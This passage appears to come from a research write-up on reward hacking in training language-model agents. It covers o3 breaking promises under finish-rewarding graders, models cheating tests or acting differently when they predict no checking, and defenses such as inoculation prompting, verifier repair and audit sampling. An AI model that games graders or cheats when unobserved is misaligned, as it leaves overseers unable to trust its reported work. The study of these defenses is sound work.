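| Version of o3 | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Breaks it if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

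In another experiment, a model trained specifically to cheat on tests shifted its behaviour towards the grader by 86 points on average, compared with 33 for the original model.

A model whose goal is to satisfy the grader is hard to detect from its rewards. It behaves like a model whose goal is to do the task, except when the verifier makes a mistake or the model predicts that its work won't be checked. A more accurate verifier removes opportunities to cheat, but it can't by itself show which goal the training has produced.

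A developer who can't remove every flaw in the verifier can try to limit what the model learns from those that remain. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) propose inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions explicitly ask for the unwanted behaviour, such as writing code that only passes the tests. The model then learns less of a tendency to behave that way when not asked to. They tested this by training models to imitate examples, not with reinforcement learning. *Countdown-Code* tested it with reinforcement learning and found that it almost eliminated cheating once the instruction was removed, but preserved honest performance less well than penalties did.

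### Updating the verifier during training

*The Verification Horizon* concludes that the verifier has to develop together with the policy because no fixed reward lasts. In the Qwen team's run without a monitor, clean solutions declined sharply late in training even though the test results still looked good. However, the team compared its monitor only with no monitor. Testing the conclusion directly would also require a run with a monitor whose list of patterns never changed.

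Zeng and colleagues provide better support, since repeated attacks and repairs worked much better than one repair after many attacks. The conclusion still seems too general. In Zhang's experiment with weak tests for short programs, the share of false acceptances didn't grow over 400 training steps. A complete database comparison on a machine the agent can't reach may also stay reliable for a long time for simple bookings. Verifiers for whole software projects and written reports probably do need regular repairs, because there are many more ways to satisfy them without doing good work.

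Regularly reviewing accepted attempts shows when the verifier needs repair. If 1% of accepted attempts are cheats, a reviewer has to read about 300 accepted attempts, chosen at random, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one cheat. Reviewers will probably find new exploits sooner by reading attempts at tasks where the agent has recently started earning reward much more often than by reading a random sample.

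A new verifier can also be worse than the old one. *Verifier-Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) gives a sensible rule for replacing one, although its model revises its answers without any training. The new verifier must do better on the kind of comparison the current one handles worst, win more comparisons than it loses on held-out examples, and get at most slightly worse on any existing kind of comparison. For a verifier used to train an agent, the comparisons should include every known cheat and a varied set of legitimate solutions.

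Repairing the verifier may not stop a policy that has already learned to cheat. If all eight attempts at a task use the same cheat, they all pass before the repair and all fail after it. Every advantage is zero in both cases, so the policy gets no signal to stop cheating. The developer then has to go back to a version of the policy from before the cheat spread, as Anthropic did in February, and resume training with the repaired verifier.
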